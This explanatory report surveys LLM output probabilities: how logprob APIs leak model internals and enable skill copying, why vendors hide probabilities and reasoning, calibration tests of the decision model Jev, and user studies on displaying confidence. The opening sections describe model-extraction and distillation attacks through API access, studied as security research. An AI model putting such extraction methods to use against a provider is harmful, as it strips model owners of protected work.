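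Probabilities can also reveal parts of the model itself. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the final layer of commercial models through their APIs. It also cites Finlayson and colleagues, who showed that even limited access can reveal the size of a model's hidden state. Broadly, this is possible because the final layer computes all the logits from a much shorter vector, which leaves a pattern in them.

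An API can limit the risk by returning only the K most probable tokens. How much this hides depends on the form of the numbers. Take the three cities with logits of 4, 2 and 1, and suppose the API shows only the top two. If it returns ordinary logprobs, the visible probabilities add up to 0.958, so the hidden token must have the other 0.042. If it returns raw logits, an outsider knows only that the hidden logit is at most 2. The hidden probability could then be anything from zero to

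U = (V − K) × exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) × exp(τ))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest visible logit, and Z is the sum of exp(z) over the visible ones. In the example U is 7.4 / (62.0 + 7.4), or about 0.11.

For a Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and K = 20, Nie and colleagues found that U averaged 0.91, while the hidden tokens actually had an average of 0.18 of the probability. Entropy computed from the top 20 tokens of such a model therefore leaves out how nearly a fifth of the probability is spread.

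Nie and colleagues then tested whether hiding probabilities protects a model's abilities. They trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 4.0% to 44.6%. This was the teacher, and the gain of 40.6 points was the skill to protect. The students started from the same base model, and the measure of copying was

share recovered = (student's accuracy − 4.0%) / 40.6%

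In a second experiment, the teacher had learned to write short Python programs.

| What the student learned from | Maths accuracy | Maths skill recovered | Coding skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the top K tokens | 8.8% | 12% | 46% |
| Scores of all tokens | 26.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Text written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% | 100% |

The students that learned maths from scores were trained on the teacher's distributions for maths prompts, but not on any of its written solutions. The student that learned from text was trained on 2,000 worked solutions.

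Hiding most of the scores worked well for maths. The 12% of the skill that the student recovered is hardly more than the 8% a student gained from ordinary Wikipedia text without a teacher. Hiding scores made no difference for code. But companies sell generated text, and text alone was enough to copy nearly the whole skill in both maths and code. Adding scores to the text raised the share of maths skill recovered from 96% to 103%, a small gain based on three runs of each.

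The result weakens the argument for withholding probabilities to prevent copying, because a competitor who can buy the text hardly needs them. The argument still has some merit, because the experiment copied a skill, while the attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers part of the network itself. The experiment also used a tiny model, a narrow skill, and students with the same starting weights as the teacher. Nie and colleagues conclude that hiding scores can complement controls on who may generate text, and how much, but can't replace them.

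#### Hidden reasoning

Companies have a stronger reason to hide a model's reasoning than its probabilities, because the text that transferred the maths skill consisted of worked solutions. OpenAI's API, for example, can return the reasoning in encrypted form. Returning logprobs for the reasoning would reveal it, because each logprob comes with its token.

Hidden reasoning can explain only part of OpenAI's policy. It closely fits the rule for reasoning models. According to one error message that users quote, logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", and forum users trace the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But OpenAI could return logprobs for the answer and leave out the reasoning. A user also reports that gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, had no logprobs either.

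#### Engineering cost and unstable numbers

A model computes the probabilities anyway, but delivering them takes work. Returning 20 tokens at each position of a 1,000-token answer means sending 20,000 tokens and their logprobs. The company also has to keep the feature working across models and settings, and the server errors on the GPT-5 models look like those of a feature nobody was maintaining closely. One forum user believes OpenAI ran a separate calculation for the API to hide special tokens, which would add to the work, but this is speculation.

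A hosted model's output probabilities can also change between identical requests. A company that returned them would have to explain the changes to customers whose programs depend on an exact threshold.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for short answers, because OpenAI now sells probabilities for fixed answers at a very low price.

#### A signal that would mislead

Post-training and reasoning often make models overconfident, so a company might reasonably prefer not to return a number that customers would take as the chance that an answer is correct.

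Google's conduct is evidence against this explanation, because it promoted logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also been through post-training. Withholding probabilities prevents some misuse but also removes a signal that careful users could have tested and corrected themselves.

Copying and hidden reasoning together explain OpenAI's policy best, because its restriction depends on whether the model reasons. Google's change came with a new generation of models, which fits any of these explanations.

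### Jev and the Decisions API

In autumn 2026, companies began to sell probabilities in a more limited form, through decision models. A decision model takes some text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text.

The startup TypeSafe released Jev, the first well-known System One model, on 14 September. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and is about as capable as existing language models on quick decisions. Almeida founded TypeSafe and previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

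Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes its three types of question. For a customer's message, they might be:

- **Yes or no:** is the customer asking for a refund? TypeSafe calls this type "Noul", short for Bernoulli.
- **Choice:** which of these five departments should handle the message?
- **Score:** how urgent is it, on a scale with a description of each level?

Willison, a software developer who has written free plugins for both Jev and OpenAI's version, is uneasy that Jev gives no explanation. If it marks a message as spam, the user can't ask which part led to that result. When Willison asked it whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", it ranked Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest.

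OpenAI followed with the Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it uses GPT-6 Luna and is up to ten times faster than calling Luna in the usual way. It has the same three question types as Jev and also accepts images. Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) lists prices of 10 cents per million input tokens for OpenAI and 4.2 cents for Jev, with no charge for output.

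The customer examples in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) come from companies that chose the product. One of them, the software company Box, said that it routed documents about five times faster with the same accuracy in a test of only 30 documents, and that it passed lower-confidence cases to reviewers.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists similar models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare. It advises readers to tune the threshold for each task instead of keeping the default of 0.5. Husain and Saha's site sells a course on evaluating AI systems.

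#### How a decision model gets its probabilities

Tahir shows how to build a basic version from an ordinary language model. The program labels the answers A, B, C and so on, reads the distribution for the next token, and discards every token that isn't one of those letters. Rescaling the rest gives

P(answer i) = pᵢ / (sum of p over the allowed answers)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10, and all other tokens 0.60. The program reports 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The 0.75 looks fairly confident, although the model gave most of its probability to other tokens.

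TypeSafe says that Jev has a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but it has published neither the architecture nor the reward. Outsiders can compare designs only in open models. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers posted within nine days of Jev's release and found no evidence that a specialised output design is more accurate than reading ordinary label probabilities. In one experiment with the same base model, data and training budget, both methods were 76.1% accurate. Most of the papers did not make this comparison. Tang and Zheng describe their review as an early map of the evidence.

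Jev also returns a "confidence" for each choice question, which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, where K is the number of options:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

If the highest probability is 0.7, the confidence is 0.40 with two options, 0.60 with four and 0.70 with 77. The same confidence threshold therefore means something different when the number of options changes.

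### Testing the claim of calibration

Almeida writes that all of Jev's answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores", but explains calibration as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination.

Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that TypeSafe's launch post used the predictions of the largest external models as reference probabilities. Agreement with those models doesn't show how often the answers are right, because the models may share the same mistakes.

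#### Why calibration depends on the user's data

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibrated probabilities to every customer. Jev returns the same probability for the same text and question, but the correct probability depends on where the text came from.

Suppose two companies use Jev to detect spam, and a certain kind of message is nine times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. At the first company, half of all mail is spam, so 90% of these messages are spam. At the second, 5% of all mail is spam, so the odds that one of these messages is spam are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which means 32% of them are spam. A spam probability of 0.9 for these messages would be calibrated for the first company and far too high for the second.

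The argument is sound, but it applies to every model that doesn't know its user's data. It shows that calibration can't be guaranteed in general, not how well calibrated Jev is on any particular task. A user could also include the share of spam in the question, which would help if the model used it properly. Molas doubts that Jev would, and cites a report that it gave heads a probability of 0.92 for a fair coin. In a similar test that Islam describes, Jev chose face 1 in all 400 trials of a fair die, with an average probability of 82.9%, but that face came up 19% of the time.

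Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well, and fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled examples. The site that hosts this argument also advertises Molas's services.

#### The banking trial

On 30 September 2026, Islam tested Jev on 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset in which each message belongs to one of 77 categories. The run cost about 9 cents.

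Jev's average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%. The expected calibration error was 0.086, the same as the difference between the two, so Jev must have been overconfident at nearly every level of confidence. The size of the error varied greatly: 97.5% of the answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right, and these made up 41% of all answers, but only 44% of those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

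Temperature scaling with 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error on the other messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels the error was 0.058, so adding labels evidently does little to improve a single temperature, and reducing the remaining error would require a different kind of correction.

In 6.2% of the messages, about 76, Jev gave the correct category a probability of zero. Neither temperature scaling nor a rule that falls back on Jev's second choice can fix this. Temperature scaling fails because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, so some of these zeros may be small probabilities rounded down.

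The scores were still useful for sorting messages. If the bank wanted 95% accuracy on the messages it handled automatically, it could handle about 58 to 60% of all messages that way. Islam works for Verne, which sells engineering services and could benefit if readers decide they need help with such a system. The test was also a single run on one public dataset, but its method is simple enough for users to repeat on their own messages for a few cents.

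#### Tests on other tasks

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared Jev's probabilities with human judgments of whether a passage answers a search query. On the 2021 edition of a standard test, only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. The researchers fitted Platt scaling to 2,257 judgments from the 2019 edition and applied it without changes to other data:

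| Test data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Same text collection, 2020 | 0.198 | 0.118 |
| New text collection, 2021 | 0.211 | 0.100 |
| Four collections on other subjects (average) | 0.175 | 0.206 |

The correction roughly halved the error on the 2021 data but increased it on average for the other subjects, as one would expect from Molas's argument. Using a simpler two-level question raised Jev's Brier score on the 2021 data from 0.213 to 0.322, but after separate corrections the scores for the two wordings were 0.147 and 0.156. The wording therefore mostly changed the scale of the numbers, and correction removed that difference.

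An open-weight decision model from Perplexity did as well as Jev after correction, with a Brier score of 0.144, so a user doesn't have to depend on a closed service for this. Two of the comparison's four authors work at the company Keenable, and the other two at the University of Waterloo.

The errors don't always go in the same direction. Tang and Zheng describe a study of police crash reports in which Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough, although on average they overstated how common the recorded features were (4.8% compared with 2.7%). Correcting the probabilities cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

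Two other papers seem to conflict on how well calibrated the probabilities for choice questions are. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that they are well calibrated and that those for single yes-or-no questions are slightly too low. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) finds that choice questions have the worst calibration of the three question types.

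The test questions probably explain the difference. The second paper uses questions with known probabilities, and on these Jev tends to give a very high probability to any option that is at least 50% likely. A probability of 0.95 is clearly wrong for an option designed to have a 60% chance. On an ordinary classification task, most examples have one clear answer, so the same tendency does much less harm.

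The names of the options can matter more than their meaning. In one experiment that Tang and Zheng review, Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 when researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept the description of each option. A user can check for this effect by running the same examples with neutral names.

#### Passing uncertain cases to another model

Many of the systems in Tang and Zheng's review accept Jev's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. This can save a lot of money. On a task of judging the quality of answers, one such system scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone, which scored 93.1.

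The saving depends on the two models making different mistakes. In another study, researchers took the errors about which Jev was most confident and asked other language models to judge the same cases. The other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. A confidence threshold would not have flagged these cases, and sending them to the other models would hardly have helped.

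## What people do when shown a model's confidence

Most people who use a language model see only its text, so they have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In experiments, showing people the model's confidence as well has often changed how they treat an answer, but it has rarely helped them make better decisions.

### What people infer from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence people can pick up from its explanations. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities of the answer letters or, for trivia questions, from P(True). The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated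 right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence (AUROC) | People's confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance. Their estimates were worse calibrated than the model's, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the model too much.

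In a second experiment, people saw "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Both the phrase and the length of the explanation strongly affected people's confidence. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, but long explanations didn't make them better at spotting wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

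The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as when an answer with low model confidence came with an "I am not sure" explanation. People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test a real system of this kind, but the result suggests that token probabilities can help users when a system turns them into words.

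Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate, even though it improved their estimates. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Warning people that an answer is doubtful does little to help them if they can't find a better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar result, in which confidence scores calibrated users' trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

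### Highlighting uncertain tokens

Highlighting should be more useful to people who can correct the errors they find. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers. Each had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked six people to correct each program, then highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed.

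| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave programmers no significant benefit over no highlighting. When code likely to be edited was highlighted instead, they finished significantly faster than with low-probability tokens highlighted, and they added less code than with no highlighting. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed, because 70% of attempts ran out of time both with no highlighting and with low-probability tokens highlighted, compared with 44% with likely edits highlighted.

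Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly affected what programmers edited. They left 77% of those tokens unchanged without highlights and 74% with them. Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited lowered the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%.

The reason is that a token's probability is often low where a programmer has a free choice, such as at the start of a new statement or in the name of a new variable, while an error can be very predictable. For one task that required Python, Codex wrote a program that looks like Ruby. The highlights missed the word "end", which doesn't belong in Python, presumably because it was predictable once the program had started in Ruby. In another program, the main error was an extra "0", but the highlights fell on correct words such as "if" and "return".

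The edit-based highlights are a best case for what a good signal could achieve, because they came from people correcting the same three programs. They also can't mark missing code. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the "0" highlighted submitted the program with that bug. Programmers without the highlight made the same mistake about as often, but took longer to submit their code.

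Token highlighting also had limited success with advice in ordinary text. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of items in two jars. Participants answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half of the time. In one version, tokens with a probability below 0.37 had a red background, and those between 0.37 and 0.61 had a pink one.

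On the logic questions, highlighting made people more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also seemed somewhat more likely to reject right advice. Of the three interventions, only a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice, though not on the jar questions. The sentence was the same under every answer, so it must have worked by making people examine the advice more carefully. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it.

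### Labels, percentages and sources

A chatbot could also show its confidence as a label or percentage under each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such indicators through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with people in the United States who already used AI.

The eight people they interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. But they had different ideas of what "confidence" meant:

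- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how much of the answer comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous because it gives people a reason not to check the answer, and one participant said that very confident answers gave them such a reason.

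In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

For the experiment, each of 5,151 people looked at a screenshot of one question and answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. The others saw one of five:

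- a label showing high or low confidence
- the same information in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Showing high confidence made people rate an answer as slightly more accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. Before people learned whether the answers were right, trust was highest with the simple label and lowest with the percentage, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations. In many comparisons, there was no significant difference between showing an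 indicator and showing none.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had an effect of 1.9 standard deviations. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

It makes sense that the effect vanished, because a confidence indicator is only a clue to whether an answer is right and doesn't help someone who already knows. This result doesn't show that indicators are useless, since in everyday use people usually have to decide whether to rely on an answer before they find out if it is right.

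A bigger limitation is that the researchers showed high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the indicator wasn't a reliable guide to correctness. The experiment shows how people react to an indicator, but not whether an accurate one would help them catch errors. Each person also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how far to trust the indicator, and they had no decision to make with it.

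Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that cautious indicators may be better. But the fall may have been larger partly because high confidence had raised people's trust in the first place. Deliberately understating confidence would also make the indicator less calibrated.

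### Number, colour or words

People's preferences depend on what they are doing. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, and one especially wanted them for health questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed programmers a design with exact percentages, and almost all of the programmers disliked it because they had no time to interpret numbers while coding. Several preferred lighter and darker shading, which showed them where to look first.

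There is little evidence that people learn more from a percentage than from a label. In the experiment with 5,151 people, the effect of showing high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

The evidence is strongest for showing confidence in words, because the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues is the only one of these results in which a model's real confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the exact phrase matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. None of these studies compared numbers, colours and words as ways of showing the same accurate signal.

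### Whole answer or single claim

A single score doesn't show which part of a long answer to check. Programmers complained about this when shown a design with one score for a whole program, but they also found highlights on individual tokens could be distracting. Some suggested marking whole lines or blocks of code. For ordinary text, participants in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) liked a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, although the researchers had made up the scores.

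What people like may not improve their decisions, though. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Three groups saw different displays of uncertainty, and a fourth saw none.

- **Each word.** Colouring words by token probability raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%.
- **Each step of the argument.** Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people checked less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Some may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.
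- **The whole answer.** A single score made people slightly less confident in their own answers, with no significant effect on agreement or checking.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The colours came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's stated confidence, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

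A more promising design tells people what to check and why. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains each concern and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who could check only a limited amount, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than ordinary confidence cues did. The system differs from those cues in several ways, so the test can't show which differences helped.

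For factual text, marking individual claims is probably the best default, because readers can look up each claim and semantic entropy can score it separately.

### Always shown or only below a threshold

None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they see every confidence score or only the low ones. The programmers preferred to see only likely problems, and some wanted to set the threshold themselves. If a suggestion had too many highlights, they would rather not see it at all.

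The main risk of showing only low scores is that people may assume everything else is correct, as several programmers did. Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, 5 of them false, and the system flags 10, including 3 of the false ones. A reader who checks only the flagged claims will find 3 errors and miss 2. The display needs to make clear that the system hasn't verified the unflagged claims.

### Should users see the signal at all?

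Showing people a model's confidence may help them because they already judge it from the model's text, and do so badly, while the model's probabilities often contain a more useful signal. People also want help deciding whether to trust an answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of people had noticed false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month, but only 10% thought chatbots gave them very much information for making that decision.

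One objection to showing a figure such as 85% is that it looks like a measurement even if nobody has compared it with the model's accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. The figures would therefore mislead users most on hard questions, where they most need a warning.

Another objection is that people may not know what the number refers to. Suppose an answer makes ten independent claims, each with an 85% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only about 20%, so a reader who thinks an "85% confident" label applies to the whole answer would greatly overestimate its reliability.

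These arguments are strong against showing raw token probabilities, and the highlighting experiments give little reason to show them. The arguments are weaker against a plain-language warning that is attached to a specific claim and based on a signal the developer has tested on similar questions. Such a warning would be most useful next to a source that the reader can open.
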